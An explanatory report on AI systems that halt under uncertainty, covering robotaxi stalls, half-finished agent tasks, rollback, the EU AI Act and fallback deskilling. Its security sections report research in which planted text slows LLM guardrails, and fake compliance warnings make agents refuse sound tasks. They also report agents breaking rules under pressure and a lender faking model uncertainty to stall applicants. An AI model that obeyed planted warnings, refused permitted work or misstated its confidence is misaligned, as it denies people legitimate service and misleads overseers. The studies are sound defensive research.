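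The cars coped well for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., their requests to remote workers rose well above the usual volume, and the workers took longer to answer. Some cars stayed at intersections while they waited, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service. Many of the cars had to start moving again to reach a safe state. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company directed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves.

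A small excess of requests can cause long waits. Suppose remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive. The backlog grows by five a minute, so after 55 minutes 275 cars are waiting, and the newest request will wait nearly 14 minutes. Waymo's real figures may have been very different. Its representatives declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars at a hearing in March 2026, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

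During the outage, Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least 120 seconds in which a car could not proceed without outside help, an average of nearly two per car. Waymo points out that this total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on autonomously. The rest ended with someone retrieving the car, which fits SFCTA's count of at least 63 retrievals. SFCTA refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it was probably counting stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

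The 96% figure measures only whether the cars recovered, so a two-minute stop counts the same as a 40-minute one, and harm to other people isn't counted. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo's representatives declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic. In its filing, the company said the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator to address in that proceeding, which is hard to accept given the ambulance delay alone.

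One car that waits a few seconds for confirmation does little harm, but the trouble came when many cars asked at the same time for the same reason. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem." Some robotaxis also blocked others. Stanford CIS notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote workers deal with each car separately. Testing only one car at a time would miss both problems.

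Waymo attributed the confirmation checks in its early deployment to "an abundance of caution," the same phrase the FAA used for its ground stop. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo product director told city supervisors that the cars' "cautious approach" to fully dark signals had contributed to the problem. The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as being in a blackout, so cars there request confirmation less often.

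Marking a blackout makes the gate more permissive when the streets are most disorderly. This is reasonable if the cars were mainly unsure why a light was dark, because marking the blackout resolves that uncertainty for every car at once. A car would still be uncertain whether the driver coming from the left will yield. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should also require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake might damage roads and disrupt communications as well as darken signals, and marking the region as a blackout would not solve those additional problems.

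### Stopping on a fast road, or for too long

Three months after the San Francisco power cut, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. A traffic police officer said at least 100 had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Gioino (2026) reported that some cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, and that passengers spent up to two hours in them.

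According to GDN Online, the passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to get out because of the heavy traffic. One man spent nearly two hours in a car in the middle of a ring road while trucks passed on both sides. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that he described the car's emergency call system as useless. The police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions online videos of other vehicles hitting the stopped cars from behind.

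Police attributed the incident to a "system failure", which does not establish whether an uncertainty check stopped the cars. The incident is therefore better evidence of how dangerous a stop can be than of how well the cars' software determines when to stop. The same cars would mostly have been a nuisance if they had stopped in a side street.

A state can also be safe for only a limited time. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reported that Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in July 2026 ran out of power and blocked traffic for hours. A waiting car still has to power its computers and sensors. If it has 15 kilowatt-hours left and uses 3 kilowatts, it can wait five hours. After that, it needs a tow truck, because it cannot move even if a remote worker gives it permission. The Axionic papers' assumption that temporary inaction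 is not terminal would hold for this car only until its battery ran out.

### Half-finished actions

Stopping partway through a task can be unsafe even when finishing it or never starting it would be safe. Suppose the payments company asks an agent to move its supplier records to a new database. The agent copies half of the records and connects the accounts program to the new database, and then the gate blocks the next step. The company can no longer pay the suppliers whose records are missing, and new invoices are already arriving in the new database, so switching back could lose them.

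Stopping partway through a medical procedure can also be unsafe. A surgeon who has opened an artery cannot make the patient safe by putting down the instruments. If a robot is assisting, its safe response to a fault may be to hold still, withdraw slowly or continue until the surgeon can take over, depending on the stage of the procedure.

The loss from stopping, C, therefore changes during a task, and so does the risk threshold from the payments example, (B + C) / (B + H). Take B = 1 and H = 99, as before. Before the database move begins, C = 0 and the threshold is 1%. If leaving the move half finished would mean a loss of 60, the threshold for continuing rises to 61%. If the agent could instead undo the completed steps at a loss of 10, the threshold would be 11%. A gate that applied the 1% threshold throughout would start the move only if the risk was below 1%, but could then leave it half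 finished because the risk had risen slightly above 1%.

Before each take-off, pilots determine a decision speed, known as V1. They can abandon the take-off and stop on the runway up to that speed, but above it they normally continue even if an engine fails, because too little runway remains to stop. They settle this rule in advance because they would have only a moment to work it out during the take-off.

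An agent's designers could place the strictest check just before the first step that is hard to reverse. After that step, later checks could compare stopping with finishing and undoing, and allow the agent to stop only when the task is in a consistent state. This requires assessing the whole plan, because a check that examines each command separately can't detect that a harmless-looking command begins something the agent must finish.

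### Emergency actions and partial shutdowns

A gate that blocks everything when its evaluator fails also blocks the actions that would make the system safe. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, address this in a design for robots whose plans come from a language model. Their gate fails closed for ordinary actions. However, designers may authorise a small set of emergency actions in advance, such as:

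- stopping motion
- releasing dangerous force
- returning to a marked safe position
- asking a person for help

A separate policy specifies when the robot may take each action. Chepuri and Srivastava also warn that the robot's controller must never carry out the model's unchecked plan if the gate crashes.

Setting the conditions is the difficult part, because any of these actions can cause harm in the wrong situation. A robot arm that releases its grip may drop what it is holding on someone. Even for an action as ordinary as pulling over, the Cruise car needed a condition such as "only if nobody is underneath" and a sensor that could check it. Asking for help works only if someone is ready to answer.

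During testing, Chepuri and Srivastava meant to let a robot return to base only when its battery was low, but their policy left out the battery condition, so the gate approved a return it should have blocked. When they added the condition and replayed the action, the gate rejected it. In their main tests, the gate also blocked all 109 unauthorised actions that two language models proposed. This result is evidence about ordinary blocking, not about the emergency set, which Chepuri and Srivastava proposed but did not report testing.

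A system can also shut down in stages. At the payments company, the agent could first stop paying new accounts, then limit each payment to £500, and finally prepare drafts for the clerk without sending any money. Each stage removes some risk but keeps part of the service running. The company would need to decide in advance what triggers each stage and what allows the agent to return to the previous one.

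Waymo had already reduced its robotaxi fleet when heavy rain flooded parts of the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November 2026, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). One car still blocked a flooded intersection, and another became disabled elsewhere. The smaller fleet probably limited the number of stranded cars, but these two suggest that the full pause came too late.

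A company can also withdraw a system from the places where it performs worst. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. Such a pause also keeps driverless cars off roads where a sudden stop is especially dangerous.

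### Undoing what the agent has done

Engineers usually handle half-finished actions with rollback, which returns the system to an earlier valid state. Databases do this with transactions, groups of changes that take effect either together or not at all. The database logs the changes, and if it crashes partway through a transaction, it uses the log to undo the unfinished work after restarting. The payments agent could use one transaction to mark an invoice as approved and add its payment to the bank queue, so that a stop could never leave one change without the other.

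Rollback works only on what the database controls. Once the bank has sent £4,200 to a forger, restoring yesterday's records does not bring the money back. The company needs a compensating action, such as asking the bank to recall the transfer, and that may fail. An agent should therefore finish the reversible work before taking the irreversible step. In the database move, the company could keep the old database running and up to date until it had checked the new one. The agent could then stop at almost any point, and the accounts program could keep using the old database.

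Two-phase commit is a common protocol for transactions that span several machines. A coordinator first asks every machine whether it can complete its part, then tells them all to commit or abort. A machine that has answered yes cannot safely decide on its own. If the coordinator becomes unreachable before sending the decision, the machine may have to wait while holding locks on its records, which prevents other programs from using them. Waiting avoids a wrong change but blocks other people's work, much as a Waymo car waiting at a dark traffic light blocks other traffic.

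### What the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The article does not require the system to stop by itself when it is uncertain.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Developers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but these plans are not a separate obligation. Neither article defines a safe state or specifies how long a system must be able to remain in one.

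The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these requirements from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in its third annex, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to high-risk AI in products already subject to EU safety law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The original dates may therefore have changed, and developers can check them against the current consolidated text.

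Articles 14 and 15 do not cover many of the systems discussed here. An agent that pays a company's invoices is probably not high-risk under the Act. The Act mostly leaves such requirements for cars to vehicle approval law, so the two articles do not directly govern robotaxis. They do cover AI used as a safety component in managing the supply of water or electricity. If pressing the stop button on an AI system that controls a city's water pumps also turned off the pumps, homes and hospitals could lose water. The developer would have to provide a stop that keeps the pumps running by handing them over to a simpler controller or a person.

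## Can someone force the system to stop?

If uncertainty makes a system stop, anyone who can create uncertainty can stop it. An attacker could stop the payments company's system by making genuine invoices look doubtful, or by keeping the evaluator too busy to answer, without getting a forged invoice past the gate. Security researchers call this an availability attack.

An attacker can force some systems to stop, as Lorenz and colleagues warned in 2021. They studied classifiers that answer only when a certifier can prove the answer stable. An attacker cannot make a sound certifier issue a false proof, but can prevent it from finding a valid one. The system then abstains and turns to its fallback, so the fallback becomes the real target. If the fallback is a simpler model, the system still answers but loses some integrity, meaning the quality of its answers under attack. If the fallback is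 a refusal or a human review, the system keeps its integrity but loses availability.

If the system abstains in a share a of cases, then

average usefulness = (1 − a) × usefulness of the model + a × usefulness of the fallback

average cost = cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback.

Suppose an automatic check costs 1p per invoice and a clerk's review costs £3. The model checks every invoice first, and the clerk reviews those on which the system abstains. The average cost per invoice is therefore 7p when the system abstains on 2% of invoices and £3.01 when it abstains on all of them. The clerk may run out of time long before the money runs out. At 2,000 invoices a day, a 2% abstention rate means 40 reviews. If an attacker raises the rate to 20%, the clerk receives 400, and if they can handle only 40, the backlog grows by 360 a day. Lorenz and colleagues give the similar example of an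 app store whose human reviewers are overwhelmed, which delays updates from every developer.

Researchers tested this threat by tampering with the training of small image classifiers so that a particular mark on an image would make certification fail. When they controlled the whole training process, the certifier approved 94.1% of ordinary handwritten digits at the strictest setting and none of the marked ones. The classifier still read 98.6% of the marked digits correctly, so the system was withholding answers that were almost all correct. When they could only add about 1% to the training data, the certified share of marked digits fell from 92.3% to 15.7% in one setting. The share for ordinary digits barely changed, so routine testing would probably have missed the problem.

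With one training method, designed to make answers easy to certify, the same tampering led to false passes instead of stops. The certifier still approved 93.6% of marked digits at the strictest setting, but models trained this way classified only 8.8% of marked digits correctly across all settings.

Three existing defences gave little protection. The first, removing inactive parts of a network, raised the certified share of marked digits from 15.6% to 38.0%, compared with 90.8% for ordinary digits. The other two were detectors, and they found nothing because they look for tampering that pushes a model towards one particular wrong answer. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that a fallback must be able to carry the system's full load, and that designers need a guaranteed limit on how often an attacker can force the system to abstain. Without such a limit, the payments company would have to employ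 enough clerks to review every invoice, and the agent would save it very little.

### False warnings

A language-model agent can be even easier to stop, because a warning in a document may be enough. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) took 51 pairs of sound and flawed tasks from AgentAbstain, the benchmark described earlier, and added a false compliance warning to material the agent would read in each sound task. The official records still showed no problem, so the agent should have completed the task, after checking if necessary. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed without the warning but not with it.

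| | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that stresses caution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash completed 96% of ordinary tasks (those without a warning) under both prompts. A company that tested only ordinary tasks would conclude that the cautious prompt had no drawbacks. The result for GPT-5.4 is less clear because it also completed fewer ordinary tasks under the cautious prompt (71% instead of 88%).

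The warnings were labelled as unverified, so the agents had good reason to doubt them. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro noticed that the official record listed the file as approved, but still treated the warning as authoritative. A real attacker probably wouldn't label a false warning as unverified.

Whether an agent stops may depend too much on how a warning is worded. In seven tasks, Xiao told agents about a litigation hold, which in these tasks barred them from distributing a document. DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped every time when the notice used forceful warnings and never when it gave only the underlying facts. This difference disappeared in a second set of tasks about publishing documents, so it may not be general. An agent that reacts to alarming language instead of facts would stop for a fake warning and go ahead when a real danger is described calmly.

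Xiao also tested a defence that tells the agent to check any warning from an untrusted source against official records and the content itself, and to stop only if one of them confirms the risk. In 15 document tasks with false warnings, this raised the completion rate from 13% under the cautious prompt to 100% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 27% to 100% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. It helped less in the 16 publishing tasks, where GPT-5.4 improved only from 31% to 38%.

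The experiment labelled which sources the agent could trust, but a real system would have to work that out for itself. The defence also did not reliably protect confidential material. In the publishing tasks, the three agents together leaked it in 6 of 21 runs with the defence, compared with 9 of 21 with the ordinary prompt. An attacker who can change the official records can still make the agent stop, and the agent is then right to stop on the evidence it has. The payments company could apply the same idea by having its agent check any emailed request to freeze a payment against the supplier's record, as long as outsiders cannot edit that record.

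### Slowing down the evaluator

An attacker can also stop a system by slowing its evaluator. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, studied guardrails that use a language model to reason about each action before the agent takes it. They found that text planted in material the agent reads can make the guardrail reason for much longer than necessary. Across eight models, guardrails under attack produced about 13 to 63 times as much text per check as normal. In a comparison on one of those models, six earlier attacks designed for general-purpose language models produced at most 1.2 times the normal amount.

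The delay can spread to agents that never read the text. In a system of several agents, the slowest check took more than 12 minutes, 148 times as long as normal. When four agents shared one guardrail, one affected agent reduced the system's throughput by 23.3% and made the others wait between 113 and 146 seconds. Giving each agent its own share of the guardrail's capacity would probably confine the delay to the affected agent, but some of that capacity would normally sit idle.

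If the text is in a shared software project, it can also slow down every agent that later reads the file, including other developers' agents. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the time spent on safety checks in one programming task could rise from about 138 seconds to more than 59 minutes.

Designers can set a time limit on each check, but they then have to decide whether to block the action (fail closed) or allow it (fail open) when time runs out. Zhou and colleagues tested both options with an agent that carried out ten online shopping tasks, using a limit of 30 seconds per check. Without an attack, the agent completed five tasks. Under attack, it completed three when the gate failed closed and six when it failed open. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the individual actions show the problem more clearly. The fail-closed gate blocked 34 of 55 actions. With the fail-open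 gate, the agent submitted a payment during a checkout in which 10 checks had timed out.

They considered three defences, and none solved the problem:

- A filter designed to detect planted instructions gave the texts less than a 0.1% chance of being malicious.
- A cap on the length of the guardrail's reasoning led to the same choice as a time limit. In one test, a guardrail that had used up its allowance passed malicious content that it would normally have blocked.
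- A more capable guardrail model could reason for even longer, according to Zhou and colleagues, because it follows the planted text more faithfully.

The results are mixed on whether stronger models withstand the attack better. In the shopping tests, the attack slowed GPT-4o-mini by a factor of 27.6 but DeepSeek-R1, a model built for reasoning, by only 6.9. A company should therefore measure how its own guardrail performs under attack before assuming that a stronger model would do better or worse.

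Limiting what the evaluator reads may help more. The guardrails in all four agent systems that Zhou and colleagues tested received outside content. An outsider has less influence over a classifier like Claude Code's, which reads only the user's messages and the proposed commands. Fixed rules give an outsider even less influence, because checking whether a supplier is on the approved list takes about the same time whatever the invoice contains.

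### Blocking an agent without redirecting it

An attacker who can block an agent might also be able to change what it does when it acts. The Axionic project had simulated adversaries that cut availability to about 10%, but it had not tested this possibility. In January 2026, McFadzean tested whether pressure could redirect a language-model agent that must justify every action.

*Minimal Viable Reflective Agent* (McFadzean, 2026) describes an earlier version of the gate. The agent writes a justification, and a program translates it into formal constraints without interpreting it or correcting mistakes. The system then removes the actions that the constraints forbid. A selector that cannot read the constraints or the justification chooses from the remaining actions. If the translation fails, the agent does nothing.

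The later experiments applied four kinds of pressure. The figures below come from morningstar-daemon's notes, which also record how often the agent had a real choice between actions.

| Pressure | What the agent faced | Steps with a genuine choice | Steps ending in gridlock or a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Visible rewards that it could not use as a reason | About 100% | About 0% |
| Authority | Commands, some of them coercive or deceptive | About 30–40% | About 60–70% |
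| Bureaucracy | Delays, retries and rejections | About 60% | About 30–40% |
| Strategic adversary | An opponent that adapted to its behaviour | About 57% | Elevated, with no figure given |

The project found that none of these pressures redirected the agent's choices, and concluded that an agent is easier to block than to redirect. *Failure Modes of Pressure*, a set of notes on a companion post, adds that throughput fell by more than half as the pressure increased.

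The evidence for the gate is weaker than that summary suggests, because it depends on how a control agent behaved under the same pressure. The best evidence comes from the incentives test, where rewards changed the control agent's behaviour but not the gated agent's. However, the rewards caused almost no gridlock, so this test shows resistance to redirection without blocking.

In the authority test, by contrast, neither agent ever obeyed an unauthorised command when their justifications compiled. morningstar-daemon reports this as a negative result about the commands themselves. The result cannot show that the gate protected the agent, because the control resisted just as well.

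The bureaucracy test also failed to separate the agents clearly. The planned measure was the correlation between the amount of friction and the agent's decisions, but heavy friction often blocked the agent altogether, and those blocks were counted as decisions. After a correction, the correlation was −0.171 for the gated agent and −0.302 for the control. Neither agent showed the predicted pattern of paperwork gradually pushing agents towards easier options.

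For the strategic adversary, the project used mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If X is the adversary's behaviour and Y the agent's choice, then

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is what remains of it once Y is known. A value of zero means that the two are independent. But if the adversary always does the same thing, H(X) is zero and so is the mutual information, which makes the test meaningless. This happened in an early set of runs, which the project's own validity checks rejected. Those runs also contained too few genuine choices, and the system had sometimes replaced the agent's action with a fallback action.

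After fixing these problems, the project collected 280 genuine choices, and the mutual information stayed below its limit. By the project's criteria, the adversary also did not manipulate the agent into gridlock. The result is more credible because the project rejected the earlier empty tests instead of counting them as successes. But 280 choices against one kind of adversary are not enough to rule out rare or subtle influence.

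Other agents may break the rules under pressure instead of stopping. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, found that language-model agents sacrificed safety to finish tasks they could not complete within the rules. Advanced reasoning made this worse because the models used it to justify breaking the rules. A strict gate may therefore make agents stop in some cases where they would otherwise commit a violation, although the two studies used different tests and their results are not directly comparable. *Failure Modes of Pressure* leaves open how the Axionic design would handle a medical emergency, in which the right action also has to be fast.

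### When the operator only claims to be uncertain

A system's own operator may force it to stop. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to turn away certain people without openly rejecting them. The lender makes its model report low confidence about these applicants, then puts them through slow reviews with extra demands until many give up. A regulator would see few rejections and a system that appears cautious. A payments company short of cash could delay an unwelcome supplier in the same way.

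Rabanser and colleagues proved that an operator can lower a model's confidence for a chosen group without affecting its other outputs. They demonstrated this on loan data by targeting applicants under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of the data. The model's overall accuracy was 91.7% before the change and 91.8% after it, so an audit of accuracy would not have detected the change.

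The manipulation does affect calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is right about 94% of the applicants for whom it reports 60% confidence, its stated uncertainty is false or at least badly measured. An auditor can sort test cases into bins by confidence and calculate

average calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of cases in bin m and N is the total. A small group has little effect on this average. If 2% of applicants have a gap of 34 percentage points, they add only about 0.7 points. The proposed check therefore needs to look at each bin separately, and it does. In the loan test, the average error rose from 0.9 to 2.9 points, but in the affected bin it was 11.4 points.

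A dishonest lender could also give the auditor invented confidence scores. To prevent this, Rabanser and colleagues use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove it ran its model correctly without revealing the model. Each proof took 0.42 seconds per test case for the loan model, so 1,000 cases would take seven minutes. For a large image model, it took 333 seconds per case, so 1,000 would take nearly four days.

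The check works only if the auditor's test cases include enough people from the targeted group. A model can also be badly calibrated by accident, so a failed check is a reason to investigate, not proof of discrimination. A lender with honest confidence scores could still choose a threshold that sends most of one group to a slow review, so an auditor would need to examine the threshold and the review process separately.

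### When a forced stop is better than a forced mistake

If an attacker wants the system to do something harmful, a forced stop is usually the better outcome. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) presents a gate for agents that schedule industrial maintenance. The gate checks each prediction of a machine's remaining life against physical limits, such as the rule that remaining life should not increase as the machine runs. It refers implausible cases to a person.

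An attacker who interfered with sensor readings could force the ConfGuard gate to refer 96.1% of decisions to people, but the agent did not order any wrong maintenance as a result. The cost per decision rose from $6.90 to $43, nearly all of it for staff time. Under a different attack, which aimed to cause wrong decisions, ConfGuard cost $55, compared with $587 for an agent protected only by its prompt and $1,065 for an unprotected one.

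The $43 average cost depends on the staff keeping up. *ConfGuard* prices a machine failure at $50,000. If overloaded staff missed one such failure in every 92 decisions, the average cost would rise by about $543, to roughly the $587 that wrong decisions cost when the agent is protected only by its prompt.

Arunkumar and colleagues argue that a forced stop is at least easy to notice. Their gate normally refers no more than about 5% of cases on average, so a rate of 96% is a clear sign of an attack. They suggest an automatic alarm and a limit on referrals from each machine, but they tested neither. A limit would need a rule for the cases above it, and that rule would again have to fail open or fail closed.

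A smaller attack may be much harder to see. A system that makes 1,000 independent decisions a day and refers 5% of them will average 50 referrals a day, typically varying by about seven either way. An attacker who cares about only ten decisions could force the system to refer them without the increase standing out.

The balance also depends on what the attacker wants and how long the stop lasts. A thief who sends a forged invoice gains nothing if the gate blocks it, but blocking genuine invoices helps a competitor who wants the packaging firm to run out of cash. A forged payment costs the company £4,200 once. If a stoppage costs the company and its suppliers £300 a day, an attacker who keeps it going for more than two weeks does more damage than the forger.

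Repeated false alarms may also lead people to switch the gate off. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) shows that attackers can alter harmless images so that guardrails reject them, and warns that frustrated users may disable the guardrails. With the gate off, an attacker could then get harmful actions through.

Where stopping is dangerous, an attacker can cause harm just by making the system uncertain. Someone who does this to a robotaxi on a fast road can leave its passengers stopped in fast traffic. Emergency actions authorised in advance could help the car reach a safer place, but only if the attacker cannot also interfere with the sensors used to determine when those actions are safe.

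## What happens when people depend on a system that often stops?

When a system stops, its work passes to a fallback, and people who face frequent stops look for ways to avoid them. A count of wrong actions measures neither effect. A system that rarely stops gives people less reason to switch off the mechanism that makes it stop, but it also leaves the fallback out of practice.

### Why the fallback gets worse

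Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a person took over if something went wrong. Designers often distrusted operators, but still left them all the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, including emergencies.

Operators lose physical skills that they don't use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new target level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After years of watching an automated plant, an expert may perform like a novice. Operators also tend to take over when the process is already going wrong, which requires more skill than ordinary work.

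Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people remember best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. On manually controlled plants, some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

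The clerk at the payments company faces the same difficulties. When the clerk handled every invoice, they knew what the packaging firm's invoices normally looked like. After a year in which the agent paid nearly all of them, the clerk may no longer notice a changed account number, and a new clerk may never have learned to look for one.

Frequent stops can help people keep their skills. Bainbridge pointed out that operators who deal with alarms throughout the day get plenty of experience, so the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. An agent that refers 40 invoices a day to a clerk gives the clerk regular practice, at least on doubtful cases, while one that runs for eleven months before failing gives none.

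Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. The payments company could send the clerk one invoice in 50, chosen at random. With 2,000 invoices a day and £3 per review, that would cost £120 a day, which is part of the cost of having a person as the fallback. Making the agent fail on purpose would be a worse way to provide practice, because operators stop trusting a system that seems unreliable.

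### Evidence from colonoscopy

Some of the best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. The system was active on some dates but not others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

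The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the result.

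However, the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking for adenomas. The average number of advanced adenomas found per procedure did not change.

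Doctors using the AI system found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures. This was lower than their rate without it a few months earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The result is puzzling because an analysis of 20 trials had found that AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. The doctors' own detection may have fallen enough to cancel this benefit, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, but we can't tell which from this study.

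*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, identified this study as the only direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after using it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later trial in Norway, found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI. The table shows the share of procedures in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

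| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. The less experienced doctors gained an average of about 17 months of practice between those phases, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

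Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation for the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a fallback, because the clerk has to take over on a day when the agent would normally be working, without months to readjust.

In both studies, the doctor still performed the whole procedure and the AI only pointed things out. The clerk gets no practice on invoices the agent handles from start to finish, so the clerk might lose more skill than the doctors did. As the clerk gets worse, each stop costs the company more, so the threshold it set when it installed the agent goes out of date.

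### When everyone loses the system at once

Even a well-trained fallback can be too small when many people lose the same kind of service at once. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at the same time on the morning of 3 September 2026. OpenAI blamed a routing error for its outage, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. These outages came from ordinary faults, not from gates blocking uncertain actions, but they show that several AI services can fail together.

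All three companies had restored service by 1:07 p.m. Eastern time. Grok's outage was the longest, at 3 hours and 37 minutes. The outages also affected programming agents and the interfaces that other companies' software uses to access the models. ITPro quoted a warning that even short interruptions can disrupt several teams in a business that relies on AI for customer service and software development.

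Users of one model also share the services that support it, so a single fault can disrupt many of them at once. In July 2026, a configuration update disrupted an internal OpenAI service that handled logins and other essential functions. According to OpenAI (2026), users had trouble with ChatGPT, its programming agent Codex and its developer interface during two periods totaling about 85 minutes.

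Protective systems can cause such failures too. Two days before that update, maintenance at one of OpenAI's suppliers disrupted network traffic. OpenAI (2026) reported that after service first recovered, the supplier's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic, caused a second wave of disruption. This second wave was in effect a false block that hit many customers at once. The whole incident lasted nearly seven hours.

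Suppose 1,000 companies each have a payments agent that is unavailable 1% of the time. If the agents fail independently, about ten are down at any moment, and a temp agency with enough clerks to cover 30 companies would almost never run short. If all the agents use the same model and fail only when it does, all 1,000 companies need clerks at once. The agency can then cover only 30 of them, even though each agent's average availability is the same as before. A shared evaluator creates the same risk. If an update causes it to flag a common invoice format as suspicious, every company that relies on it stops paying those invoices on the same day.

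A second provider helps if its failures are independent of the first provider's. Two services that are each down 1% of the time would both be down at once for about 53 minutes a year, compared with 88 hours for one service alone. But on 3 September, Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), a status page for users at Duke University, listed problems with OpenAI's services and Claude at the same time for about an hour. eWeek reported that the cause of the overlap remained unclear. A company that wants protection from simultaneous outages should keep a fallback that needs neither service, such as a list of regular suppliers that simple software can pay.

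### How people get round a gate

Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Those operators probably wanted to use their skills, but people also take back control when automation demands too much attention.

The MiniMed 670G, an early automated insulin pump that the US approved in 2016, adjusts a patient's background insulin using a glucose sensor. If the sensor data are missing or look unreliable, or if glucose stays high for too long, the pump leaves automatic mode and returns to preset doses. This fallback is sensible, but getting back into automatic mode can require a finger-prick test. Laurel Messer and colleagues reported in 2020 that 28 of 92 young users (30%) gave up automatic mode within six months. Those who gave it up complained most about calibrating the sensor, the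 number of alarms and the time it took to keep the system working. Not all of these complaints concern exits from automatic mode, so frequent stopping was only part of the problem. Young people whose diabetes was less well controlled at the start were more likely to give up automatic mode, although they probably had the most to gain from it.

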